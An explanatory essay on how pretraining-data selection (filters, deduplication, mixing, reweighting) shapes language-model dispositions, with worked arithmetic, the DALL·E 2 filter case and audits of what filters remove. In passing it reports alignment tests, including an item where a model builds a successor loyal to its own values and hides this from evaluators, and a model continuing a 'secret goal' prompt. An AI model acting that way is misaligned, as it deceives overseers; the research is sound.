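# How the selection of training data shapes the dispositions of AI models

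## What a training corpus leaves out and how a model's dispositions are measured

A language model learns from text that people and programs have selected, and the selection affects what the model later tends to say. For example, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State media control influences large language models* that when a chatbot is asked the same question about China's leaders in Chinese and in English, the Chinese answer is usually more favourable to China's government. The two answers differ in valence, which means how favourable or unfavourable a text is toward its subject. This difference comes partly from which Chinese and English texts the model learned from, and that depends on how developers assemble the training corpus.

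### From the web to a finished model

A model first trains on a pretraining corpus, a large body of text (or of images with captions) from which it learns to predict what comes next. No corpus holds everything people have written, or even everything on the web. Each step in building a corpus makes some items more likely to be included than others, and the resulting difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it could have been trained on is a selection effect.

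Most developers now say little about how they select training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on English-language models and found no account of how the developers of GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 or DeepSeek-V3 filtered harmful text. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. It published the data behind its Olmo 3 models, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give counts for most of the selection steps.

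The raw material is mostly Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of more than 300 billion web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the archive has no pages that require a login, which excludes much of social media, and that English usually makes up nearly half of a month's crawl. The crawler also obeys robots.txt, a file in which site owners name the crawlers they don't want, so sites whose owners object are scarcer in the archive than on the web. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) reports that, in a sample of registered Slovak sites, 4.78% of those missing from a Common Crawl list had opted out of AI training, compared with 2.94% of those on it.

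A page that a crawler copied in 2015 stays in the archive even if its owner blocks all crawlers in 2024. Some researchers have therefore removed older copies of pages from sites that now object to crawling. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) reports that doing this to FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, removed 8% of its tokens (the word-pieces in which models read text). *Apertus* (2025) reports that the team behind the open multilingual model of the same name deleted objecting sites from every crawl since 2013 and lost more English text than text in other languages.

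Developers next apply filters, which are rules or classifiers for choosing which documents to keep. Olmo 3 began with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents. Its developers removed pages from a list of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. To filter by language, developers use a program that estimates how likely a page is to be in English, then drop pages that score below a cutoff they choose. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists a cutoff of 0.50 for Meta's LLaMA and 0.99 for Google's C4 corpus, though the two used different programs. Language filtering leaves out speakers of other languages, and it can also drop English pages from countries where sites mix languages.

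Removing duplicates then took Olmo 3's web text down to 9.7 billion documents. The first pass removed exact copies, which made up 67% of the pool. A second removed near-copies, keeping only the most recently crawled version of each, and a third cut long passages that recurred inside otherwise different pages. This process discards older versions of a page and any record of how often people had copied a text. Ettinger and colleagues consider the number of copies a weak sign of quality and accept the loss, since they can repeat the better documents later. If fifty newspapers each rewrite the same press release, all fifty versions may remain in the corpus.

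Many developers also screen for offensive content. A blocklist drops any document that contains a listed word, so it removes pages that discuss an insult as well as pages that use it. A toxicity classifier, trained on examples that people labeled as hateful or profane, scores whole passages instead. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that both methods tend to remove sentences that name women at higher rates than sentences that name men.

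A quality filter is a classifier that keeps documents resembling a chosen reference set. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the reference set was Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For Olmo 3, it was mostly chatbot conversations and instruction examples, along with explanations from a Reddit forum, so a page presumably scores well when it reads like a helpful answer. Lucy and colleagues found that some quality filters in effect select by topic.

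Developers then decide how much of each source to use. Upsampling means adding or repeating documents of one kind so that they make up a larger share of training. Olmo 3's developers had 137 billion tokens of code and upsampled them to 409 billion. They sorted web pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, into 20 quality levels. In one example, they discard the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeat the top 5% seven times. To set the topic weights, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to choose the mixture they predicted would do best on a set of test tasks. That mixture was weighted heavily towards science, mathematics and software. The tests measured ability, so the procedure would not reveal whether the mixture also shifted the model's attitudes.

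Midtraining is a late stage of this first training that uses a smaller, selected set of documents. For Olmo 3, it covered 100 billion tokens, compared with almost six trillion in the earlier stage. Web pages fell from about three-quarters of the mixture to little more than a quarter, and over half of the tokens came from synthetic documents, which a model writes for a chosen purpose. One of these sources consists of Reddit discussions that GPT-4o mini turned into multiple-choice questions. The developers took the discussions only from academically relevant forums, and turning them into questions removed the posters' own manner of writing.

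The model at this point is a base model, which can continue a text in the voice of a preacher, a troll or a textbook. Post-training turns it into an assistant, first by fine-tuning it on example answers (fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small set of examples) and then by training it on preferences or rewards. This makes most of those voices rare, though it deletes nothing from the corpus. A persona is the kind of speaker a model behaves like when it answers, and post-training favours one persona over the rest. To study a new corpus without training a model from scratch, researchers often give an existing base model more next-word training on that corpus, which is called continued pretraining.

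### Three ways a corpus becomes one-sided

A corpus is one-sided when one viewpoint, period, source or portrayal of a subject strongly outweighs the others. This can happen because material is missing, because there is too much of one kind of material, or because the coverage of a subject is ample but nearly all slanted the same way.

Waight and colleagues describe several ways China's state media and censorship affect the text available for training. Censorship removes criticism before crawlers can find it. Many newspapers print the same government scripts. State outlets also often publish without a paywall, while some large commercial papers are suing to keep their articles out of training data. Official text is therefore plentiful and easy to collect, and the resulting coverage of leaders and institutions is extensive and flattering.

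Slanted portrayal is the easiest of these to miss, because a count of documents by topic won't reveal it. For example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, wanted a corpus with little discussion of AI, and their blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, some of it surely by accident. The web has plenty of text about AI, but they worry that much of it, from science fiction to technical papers on deceptive systems, shows AI behaving badly.

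How to repair a corpus depends on whether the problem is an excess, an omission or a slant. Reweighting, which means counting some training examples more than others to undo a known selection effect, can correct an excess of one source. It can't correct an omission, because there are no examples to weight. It can correct a slant only if enough documents with the rarer portrayal exist. If they don't, someone has to write them, and Tice and colleagues had models produce synthetic documents for that purpose.

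### Measuring what a model tends to say

A disposition is a stable tendency in what a model says or does across many prompts. Two models can have the same knowledge and abilities but different dispositions. For example, both may be able to name the party governing China and translate a Chinese editorial, while only one describes China's government as democratic however the question is worded.

Tests easily confuse a model's dispositions with its abilities. A model that cannot handle multiple-choice questions will appear to have no preferences, so Tice and colleagues included a billion tokens of such questions in midtraining before they tested anything. A base model also has no single persona to measure, so they began their prompts by telling the model that it was an AI assistant, and their results apply only to that persona.

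Their main test is a forced choice between two actions. In one item, the model is told that it is designing its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals, at the expense of its own preferences, or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators. The score is the share of items on which the model picks the bad option. Because models react to trivial details of layout, the researchers averaged over four question formats and both answer orders. Researchers write both answers, so a model that would have refused the task or asked a human can't do either. A model that picks at random will score about 50%, so a middling score may reflect either mixed leanings or random choice.

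In a sentence-completion test, the model finishes a sentence in its own words. A researcher might supply "The family next door came from Nigeria, and they were", collect a few hundred continuations and score how positive or negative each one is. The weak point is the scoring. A program that counts unpleasant words will mark "fleeing a brutal war" as hostile to the family, though the sentence is sympathetic. Human judges do better but cost more. Waight and colleagues, who used full questions instead of sentence openings, showed nine research assistants pairs of unlabelled answers, both in the same language, and asked which was more favourable to China's government. For larger batches they used another language model as the judge, which risks adding that model's leanings to the measurement.

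Paired prompts are meant to differ only in the group they mention or the language they use. A researcher might request a job reference for a surgeon called Maria and then for one called Mario, or ask "Is China an autocracy?" in English and in Chinese. Changing only one thing is hard in practice. A translation, for example, also changes a sentence's length, its phrasing and how the model splits it into tokens.

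Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, measured how much this matters. His 362 English items each have a short context and two main continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. If a and b are the average log-probabilities per token that a model assigns to the two, the item's score is

S = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

which is 0.5 when the model finds both equally likely and rises toward 1 as it leans to the stereotype. Ten models averaged 0.536 in English, and every one of them scored lower in each of seven other languages. But merely rewording the English items typically moved a model's average by 0.008, about as much as the drop for Spanish (0.007). The drop for Hindi, 0.030, was clearly larger.

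Even the Hindi result does not show less prejudice, because strong preferences in opposite directions average out to 0.5, the same score as no preference. The models' preferences on translated items were about as far from neutral as in English, but they followed a different pattern. Across the languages, an item's English score correlated at only 0.23 with its score in translation, compared with 0.48 for its score after rewording.

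Questionnaires are the fourth common tool. A political one might ask how strongly the model agrees that the government should reduce differences in income. To measure personality, Tice and colleagues used TRAIT, a multiple-choice test that covers the "Big Five" traits of academic psychology, such as extraversion, and the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Each question has four possible answers, two high on the trait and two low, and the score is the share of high ones. Such tests are easy to run and produce simple profiles. Their main weakness is that the case for trusting them is based on people, whose answers have some known relation to how they act. A model that answers "strongly agree" may still write a balanced essay on the same question. Kumar cites a rule from psychometrics that scores from two versions of a test are comparable only if both versions measure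 the same thing. The rule seems at least as important when the second version is given to a machine.

### Kinds of evidence

Theoretical work can show what a learner will do under a given selection rule if certain assumptions hold, but not whether real models meet those assumptions. Audits of filters compare the data before and after filtering, which establishes that a corpus changed but not that any model did. Controlled training experiments can show cause because they vary the data and hold the rest fixed, but they require a lot of computing. Each of the models that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, even though 6.9 billion parameters is small by commercial standards. Continued pretraining takes far less computing, but Waight and her co-authors caution in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that recently added documents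 tend to influence a model more. Models trained only on a closed historical collection, such as everything in print before a certain year, can show what a model does without later material, if the collection really is closed. However, the past differs from the present in many ways at once, so the cause of any one trait may stay unclear. Audits of deployed chatbots test the systems people use and can establish that answers vary with language or subject. But outsiders cannot see the corpus or undo the post-training, so a match between a country's media and a chatbot's answers may have other causes.

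## How selection changes what a model learns

Let x be a document that could enter a corpus, p(x) its share of all the available text, and p(kept | x) its chance of getting through every step from the crawl to the last filter. Bayes' rule then gives the document's share of the finished corpus:

p(x | kept) = p(kept | x) p(x) / p(kept)

The term p(kept) is the fraction of all text that the filter keeps. A document's share of the training data grows if its chance of being kept is above that average and shrinks if it is below. Strictness alone does not change these shares, since a filter that drops half of all text at random leaves them the same.

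A model trained to predict text fits p(x | kept), not p(x). Training lowers the average of −log q(x) over the corpus, where q(x) is the probability the model gives to a document. For a large corpus, this average equals a constant plus a measure of the mismatch between q and p(x | kept), which is zero only when the two are identical. The discarded text does not enter the calculation. A real model never matches its corpus exactly. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a language model as a smoothed version of the distribution of texts. This smoothing lets a model assign a probability to sentences that no one has written.

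### Selecting topics and selecting opinions

Economists have studied this problem closely, mostly because much of their data comes from surveys. People decide whether to answer a survey, so those who answer aren't a random sample. In *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error*, Heckman (1979) treated the resulting error as the effect of a variable missing from the analysis. His method first estimates how likely each observation was to enter the sample, then uses that estimate to correct the regression.

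Heckman's procedure applies only to linear regression. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, took the problem to machine learning and asked what the selection depends on. Her examples have features and a label. For text, the nearest equivalents are a document's topic, t, and what it says about that topic, v. Within one topic, the formula becomes

p(v | t, kept) = p(kept | t, v) p(v | t) / p(kept | t)

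If whether a page is kept depends only on its topic, p(kept | t, v) equals p(kept | t), the two terms cancel, and the mix of opinion on that topic stays the same. Suppose a developer deletes a random nine-tenths of the pages about immigration. The model will raise the subject less often, and its estimate of the mix of opinion will be less precise because it has fewer examples, but it should not lean further to either side.

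Zadrozny tested the effect of skewed selection on the standard Adult dataset by making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training data as older people. With logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a label directly from the features, the harm from the skewed sample shrank as the sample grew. With naive Bayes, a cruder method that treats the features as independent once the label is known, the error rose as she added more skewed data. A language model is closer to logistic regression, because it estimates the next word directly from the words before it. That is only partly reassuring, because the logistic regression result assumes a model flexible enough to be right everywhere. A model without that flexibility will fit the common cases in its corpus at the expense of the rare ones.

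The cancellation also requires t to include everything that affects whether a document survives, which is rarely true for text. Filters select on style, length and source as well as topic, and selecting on style also selects on opinion when the two are correlated. For example, if supporters of a new mine publish consultants' reports and opponents post on a local forum, a quality filter that prefers formal prose will keep more of the supporters' documents, even though nobody designed it to filter views about the mine.

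When a text's chance of being kept depends on the view it expresses, selection multiplies the odds of one view against another by the ratio of their keep rates. If two views start with equal amounts of text, and text expressing the first is kept twice as often, the first view ends up with two-thirds of the remaining text.

The formula does not apply where p(kept | x) is zero. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) assumes that every item has some chance of selection. If a corpus contains no first-hand accounts by members of some group, the training loss does not determine how the model should continue such an account. The model will still continue it by extrapolating from similar text, perhaps memoirs by other people or outsiders' descriptions of the group. Two models with different designs could extrapolate differently from the same corpus, and training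 would not reveal an error in either.

### A filter that removes hostile text and raises its share

In an invented example, a crawl contains 10,000 documents about a minority group, 2,000 of them hostile. The developer applies a blocklist that includes some medical terms and some words the group's members use for themselves. Hostile writers mostly use coded insults that aren't on the list, so the filter removes 10% of the hostile documents and 40% of the others.

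| | Before | Chance of survival | After | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile documents | 2,000 | 0.9 | 1,800 | 1/0.9 | 2,000 |
| Other documents | 8,000 | 0.6 | 4,800 | 1/0.6 | 8,000 |
| Hostile share | 20% | | 27.3% | | 20% |

The formula gives the same answer, 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.66 = 0.273, where 0.66 is the fraction of documents that survived. A developer could truthfully announce the removal of 200 hostile documents, but a model trained on the remaining documents would learn from a more hostile portrayal of the group than one trained on the raw crawl.

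Reweighting reverses this by weighting each kept document by the inverse of its chance of being kept. In training, the weight multiplies the document's loss, which has roughly the same effect as repeating the document. Cortes and colleagues prove that with exact weights, the expected weighted error on the selected sample equals the error on the full distribution. Their weights have p(kept) as the numerator instead of 1, but this scales every weight by the same constant, so each document's share of the total weight stays the same.

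Suppose that 500 of the 8,000 other documents were memoirs by members of the group, and that the filter removed all of them. Their weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. The weights in the table would still bring the hostile share back to exactly 20%, because the surviving neutral documents would be counted in place of the memoirs. A developer who checked only the hostile share would conclude that the repair had worked.

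Even when some documents of a kind survive filtering, the developer has to know what fraction survived. Finding out requires sorting documents into kinds and counting each kind before and after filtering, which is impossible for anyone who has only the filtered corpus. Cortes and colleagues tested how much errors in the estimated rates matter. They took nine data sets for predicting numerical quantities and removed examples unevenly from each, deliberately choosing patterns of removal that left a lot to correct. Weights based on the true survival rates reduced the error on all nine, and so did weights based on rates estimated by grouping similar examples and counting the survivors in each group. On one data set, the error fell from 0.903 without weights to 0.610 with the true rates and 0.635 with the estimated ones. Another method, which picks weights so that the average features of the sample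 match those of the full data, did worse than no weights on four of the nine.

Strong selection is harder to correct by reweighting. If a filter keeps 1% of some kind of document, each document kept gets a weight of 100, so ten documents represent a thousand. The model then trains on any oddity in those ten as if it were a common trait. Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, warn that reweighting with limited data produces large estimation errors in such cases.

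*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) defines selection bias as a difference between the chances of selection in training and in use, so whether a corpus is biased depends on what it is used for. In the invented case, the weights restore the proportions of the raw crawl, where a fifth of the documents were hostile. They don't bring the corpus any closer to what the public thinks of the group, or to a fair description of the group.

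### The DALL·E 2 filters

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company ran into this problem in 2022 while preparing the training data for DALL·E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. OpenAI wanted to remove graphic violence and sexual content from hundreds of millions of captioned images. It trained a classifier for each category, starting from a few hundred examples of what to remove and what to keep, then had people label the images the classifiers were likely to get wrong. It set the thresholds to catch nearly everything objectionable, even though this also removed many harmless images, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget something it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the data set, and most of the removed images did not violate the company's content policy.

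To check the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended, but also fewer images of women. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew almost only men.

OpenAI suggested two causes. The original images may have shown women in sexualised settings more often than men, so that even an accurate filter would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have been biased themselves. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* gives the same two reasons for the next version of the generator. The company measured the effect on the data by counting words in the captions, and found that the filters had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

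These figures are too small to explain the pictures of chief executives. The filter kept 94% of captions mentioning men and 86% of those mentioning women, which multiplies the odds of a man by 1.09. A ratio of 60 men to 40 women in the captions would have become about 62 to 38. Perhaps the filters removed images of women in business settings at a higher rate than images of women overall, or perhaps the generator exaggerated a modest imbalance. OpenAI gives no counts of the generated images, so the size of the effect on the model is uncertain, though its direction matches the change in the captions.

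OpenAI then reweighted the data. In its example, a filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs from a balanced set, and doubling the loss on every remaining dog restores the balance. To avoid choosing categories by hand for the real data, the company trained another classifier to predict whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered set. An image to which the classifier assigns an 80% probability of being from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Because the classifier was trained on equal numbers of images from both sets, that ratio estimates p(x) / p(x | kept). By the selection formula, this equals p(kept) / p(kept | x), the weight that Cortes and colleagues use.

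OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak. The filters follow a fixed rule, so each image's chance of survival is either one or zero, and a perfect classifier would have changed nothing because the formula would give every surviving image the same weight. A weak classifier picks up only broad categories, such as pictures of women, so the survivors in a depleted category get more weight. This assumes that the surviving pictures can stand in for the lost ones. The assumption is reasonable for restoring the number of women but doubtful for restoring what they were doing in the lost pictures, though nobody wanted to restore that where the pictures were pornographic.

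When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights, its output came much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts that had exposed the problem. OpenAI also recounted the caption words with the weights applied, which tested the training data, not the model's output. The fall in "woman" shrank from 14% to 1%, and "man" went from a fall of 6% to a rise of 1%. (OpenAI's own sentence lists the two words in the opposite order; the matching here follows The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*.) OpenAI said it was correcting only the bias the filters had added, so a preference for male chief executives in the original images would remain.

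### How sampling enlarges a majority

A model can fit its corpus perfectly and still give answers more one-sided than the corpus, because of how developers sample from it. Most text generators have a temperature setting, T. The generator raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while lower temperatures make likely tokens even more likely.

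Suppose 60% of a corpus describes a policy as "wise" and 40% as "foolish", and the model has learned exactly those probabilities. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares them to 0.36 and 0.16, so "wise" appears 0.36/0.52 = 69% of the time and "foolish" 31%. If the most likely word is always chosen, "wise" appears every time, and someone who saw only the answers would think the whole corpus agreed.

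Sampling at a low temperature favours the majority response, so it can also hide hostility found in a minority of the training text. In the earlier example, hostile documents made up 20% of the text before filtering and 27.3% after. If a single word decides whether an answer is hostile, a temperature of 0.5 lowers these shares to 5.9% and 12.3% of answers. Both models look milder than their corpora, but the relative gap between them is larger. The filter multiplied the odds of hostility in the corpus by 1.5, and sampling at this temperature squares that factor to 2.25.

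Small selection effects matter most when opinion is nearly balanced. If a filter moves a view from 48% to 52% of the text on a yes-or-no question, a program that always picks the most likely answer will switch from never giving that view to always giving it.

This arithmetic assumes that a single word carries the whole opinion, which is often false. Suppose that supporters of a chemical call it "safe", "harmless" or "fine", each in 20% of the corpus, while opponents in the other 40% always say "dangerous". The most likely word is "dangerous", although most of the text favours the chemical. At a temperature of 0.5, "dangerous" would appear 57% of the time. A side that repeats a fixed phrase therefore has an advantage over one whose members choose their own words. The identical government scripts in China's newspapers are an example of such repetition.

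### Why a change on one topic may affect others

So far, selecting text about a topic has changed only what a model says about that topic. Some researchers expect wider effects, because they think a model's predictions depend partly on who seems to be speaking. In symbols,

p(next word | context) = Σ p(a | context) p(next word | context, a)

where the sum runs over kinds of author, a. The context shifts the probabilities of the different authors, and each author has a range of characteristic things to say next.

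Andreas built a toy version of this, an encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. Some believe one set of statements, some believe a different set, and some believe everything in both, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 documents of ten statements each and trained a small neural network on them without author labels. About a third of the documents the network then produced fitted each kind of author. After only five tokens of an article, a simple readout of the network's internal state identified the author type with 98% accuracy. Although the network as a whole had no consistent view of its toy world, setting its internal state to the average for the first kind of author made 89% of its output consist of that author's statements.

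The web is much more varied than three invented author types with fixed beliefs. Andreas cites a more natural case, a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews in 2017. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable, though an attitude toward a product is much narrower than a personality. The unit predicted star ratings that the network had never seen with 92% accuracy, and forcing it high or low made the generated reviews positive or negative.

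If models do track authors in this way, a filter that removes certain people's documents also removes their views on everything else those documents discuss. This follows from the selection formula alone. A stronger claim is that the model carries traits over to situations the corpus doesn't cover. An ideal predictor with ample text on two subjects doesn't need to use one to predict the other, because the text on each is enough. But when a user asks a newly built assistant about a dilemma that no one has written about, the model has to base its answer on a guess about what kind of speaker the assistant is.

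Marks, Lindsey and Olah, of the AI company Anthropic, develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) and say that it did not originate with them. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They suggest asking what sort of character would give the reply that a developer trains the model to give to a prompt. The training should make the Assistant more like that character in general, including on subjects that don't appear in the example.

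In out-of-context learning, a model acts on a statement from its training data that does not appear in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the claim that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it replied in German, though they had given it no examples of Pangolin doing so. Tice and colleagues propose that descriptions of badly behaved AI systems could lead a model to behave badly through the same mechanism.

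The rival account is that a model learns only local associations, meaning which words tend to follow which in contexts that share a subject or wording. Marks and colleagues mention a similar view, on which assistants rigidly match inputs to their training data. In one of their examples, they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing its "secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". They take this as a sign that the model draws on a stock character, the AI from stories about machines taking over. But local associations could also explain it, since "paperclips" commonly follows mentions of an AI's secret goal. Pangolin is harder to explain this way, because a link between the words "Pangolin" and "German" should produce talk about German rather than sentences in German.

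Inconsistent answers are evidence for local associations. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong tendency to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions about basic arithmetic, which is the kind of habit the local account predicts. They argue that the model is trying to portray one character and failing, like an actor given contradictory stage directions. This could be right, but if every incoherent answer counts as a poor portrayal, incoherence cannot be evidence against the persona account, and its supporters need to specify what evidence would count against it.

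The accounts differ most clearly on how far the effects of training data should spread beyond its topic. Suppose a developer adds a large amount of hostile writing about one ethnic group. If models learn only local associations, the effect should be strongest for prompts that name the group, weaker for groups that writers describe in similar terms, and absent for unrelated questions, such as whether to obey a court order. If models infer what kind of person is speaking, the effect should spread to whatever else such writers tend to believe. People who write hostile tracts may also distrust courts, so answers about court orders could shift even though the two subjects share little vocabulary. By the same reasoning, hostile remarks quoted in a judge's ruling should have little effect, because they reveal little about the judge. On the local account, the remarks should have much the same effect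 whether a judge quotes them or a hostile writer asserts them.

The persona account is somewhat imprecise because the same examples can suggest different speakers. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer then trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, and her dishonesty could show up elsewhere. Or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case the denial is honest and there is no dishonesty to spread. The training examples alone don't determine which will happen. Tice and colleagues also found mixed results. Adding documents about well-behaved AI changed their base models' answers to questions that no added document covered, but adding documents about badly behaved AI did not.

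On both accounts, a disposition from pretraining can survive post-training, but the accounts differ on which dispositions survive and where. If the model learned local associations, post-training should overwrite them only in contexts that resemble its examples, so old habits would persist in less common languages and on obscure subjects. If post-training selects a persona, it should change answers even on subjects it never covered, because the selected persona replaces the others. The surviving dispositions would then be those the corpus associates with speakers like the Assistant, including any behavior it attributes to AI systems. Many depictions of treacherous robots in the corpus might therefore affect a polite assistant more than many rude forum posts would.

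Marks and colleagues give an example of post-training affecting text outside the format it focused on. They wrote a user's message that promised one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and had the model complete the message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the coin land on "heads", which meant a harmless probability problem, 88% of the time, and on "tails", which meant helping to poison a city's water, 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it tended to favour the task it usually chooses, while its base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances. Post-training had concentrated on the assistant's replies, so a change in the user's half of the conversation would be unexpected on a strictly local account. The result also doesn't fit the simplest persona account, in which the preference belongs only to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak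 into the other voices.

Finding that a trait survives post-training is therefore weak evidence for either account. Tice and colleagues report that post-training weakened the effects of their added documents but did not remove them. In an informal update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team attributes most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models to pretraining combined with fine-tuning on example answers, rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning. This leaves open how much comes from pretraining alone. A better test would compare a base model with its post-trained version on a subject absent from the post-training data. If the model relies on local associations, both versions should give much the same answers, but if post-training changes its persona, the answers should move toward what a helpful assistant would be expected to think.

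## Audits of what filters remove

A filter audit measures how often a filter removes each kind of document. The auditor takes a sample of unfiltered web pages, works out which social groups each page mentions or who wrote it, runs the filter, and compares removal rates across groups.

Text about a group and text by a group need separate audits, because the same filter may treat a newspaper report on Somali refugees differently from a Somali refugee's blog. Text about a group is fairly easy to find by searching for words or names. Text by a group is harder to identify because few web pages include much information about their author. Auditors also need a filter they can run. Most developers no longer publish their filters, so audits mostly use older public word lists and classifiers, or rebuild filters from descriptions in technical reports.

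### Early audits

In 2021, Dodge and colleagues audited the blocklist of mostly sexual words used to filter Google's C4 corpus. They searched for terms such as "lesbian" and "Muslim" in the text before and after filtering. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) recount in *Who's in and who's out?* that the list removed mentions of marginalised identities more often than others, especially mentions of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender identities.

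A year later, Gururangan and colleagues ran a rebuilt version of GPT-3's quality filter on American high school newspapers, which make a good test because their writers are all about the same age and produce the same kind of text. According to Lucy and colleagues, the filter tended to give higher scores to newspapers from wealthier, more educated and urban areas.

Lucy and colleagues identified authors from the "about" pages where site owners describe themselves. They found such pages on 10.3 million websites, took one other page at random from each site, and ran ten quality and language filters on the randomly chosen pages. Keeping only the tenth of pages that the rebuilt GPT-3 filter scored highest would keep 38% of those from news correspondents' sites. Dropping only the lowest-scoring tenth would remove 33% of those from home inspectors' sites. Quality scores were also slightly lower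 for less prestigious occupations.

Some of their results suggest that filters don't consistently favour the powerful. Individuals' pages did better than organisations' pages under nearly every filter, and a country's economic output had no significant relationship with its scores. Region did matter, with one language filter 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe. This is partly because 29% of the East Asian sites were in a single low-scoring topic, mostly about equipment for sale, but the language filters still gave Asian pages lower scores after the researchers controlled for topic and length.

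Hong and colleagues studied the filtering of DataComp, an open collection of image-caption pairs. DataComp's builders used OpenAI's CLIP model to score how well each caption matched its image, then kept the top 30%. In a sample of 12.8 million pairs, captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words, even though CLIP's developers had not trained it to detect offensive content. Hong and colleagues also ran Amazon's face-recognition software on a smaller sample. Among about 11,000 images with a single face, those the software labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42% before filtering and 64% after. Among children and teenagers, faces labelled female were more common and passed more often.

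### African American Language

African American Language is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It has its own grammatical rules, such as using "be" for habitual actions in "he be driving". In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for it in 12 open pretraining corpora, using a classifier that estimates from a text's wording whether it belongs to this variety. The classifier found it in at most 0.18% of the documents in any corpus.

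By their counts, the C4 blocklist cuts the dataset from about 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 8%. It cuts the number of documents that the classifier labels as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%.

The second figure depends on the classifier, which was often wrong. Three native speakers with training in linguistics judged 1,054 of the C4 texts it had picked out. They found features of African American Language in 45% of the texts that the classifier had given a 50% to 60% probability of being in that variety, but in only 23% of those it had given more than 90%. Many of the mistakes were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Filtering by a list of sexual words probably removes many such pages, so some of the 37% may be spam rather than African American Language.

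Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality. They used equal numbers of web documents that the classifier had labeled, with at least 80% probability, as African American Language or as White Mainstream English, the variety common on Wikipedia. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American Language documents lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters whose reference sets included Wikipedia.

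This result is weaker than it looks. In C4, the annotators confirmed at most 31% of the texts that the classifier was this sure about, so much of the first set may not be African American Language. Its documents were also about a third shorter than the others, which may explain some of the gap. Lucy and colleagues found that longer pages scored higher on nearly all the filters they tested, and *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a quality classifier whose scores were biased by document length until its developers matched the lengths of its training examples. Deas and colleagues also compared average scores instead of counting removals at a cutoff, so their result doesn't show how many documents a developer would lose.

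Deas and colleagues also tested the filters on transcripts of recorded conversations with speakers of the variety, which leave no doubt that the text is in that variety. Most filters were more likely to keep these transcripts than hip hop lyrics or tweets. But few such transcripts exist online, so they suggest that the choice of sources may affect the representation of the variety more than the choice of filter does.

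The text that survives filtering often misrepresents how people speak. The annotators thought a native speaker was unlikely to have written 51% of the texts in filtered C4 that had features of African American Language. Most of these seemed machine-written, and others were posts by company accounts imitating the variety to sell something. About 12% of the documents that the classifier picked out in filtered C4 shared long strings of words with hip hop lyrics. Filtering also made it much rarer for texts to drop the verb "is", as in "he running", which had been the most common feature before filtering.

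The blocklist achieved part of its purpose. The annotators judged 29% of the remaining texts inappropriate for a model to produce and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes, and both figures were higher without the blocklist. However, the annotators agreed about stereotypes no more than chance would predict, so the second figure combines three quite different opinions.

### Filters meant to remove harm

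Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters on the same text. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl and linked the people named in them to Wikidata, a public database that records gender and place of birth. Each sample yielded about 128,000 mentions, all of people notable enough to have a Wikidata entry.

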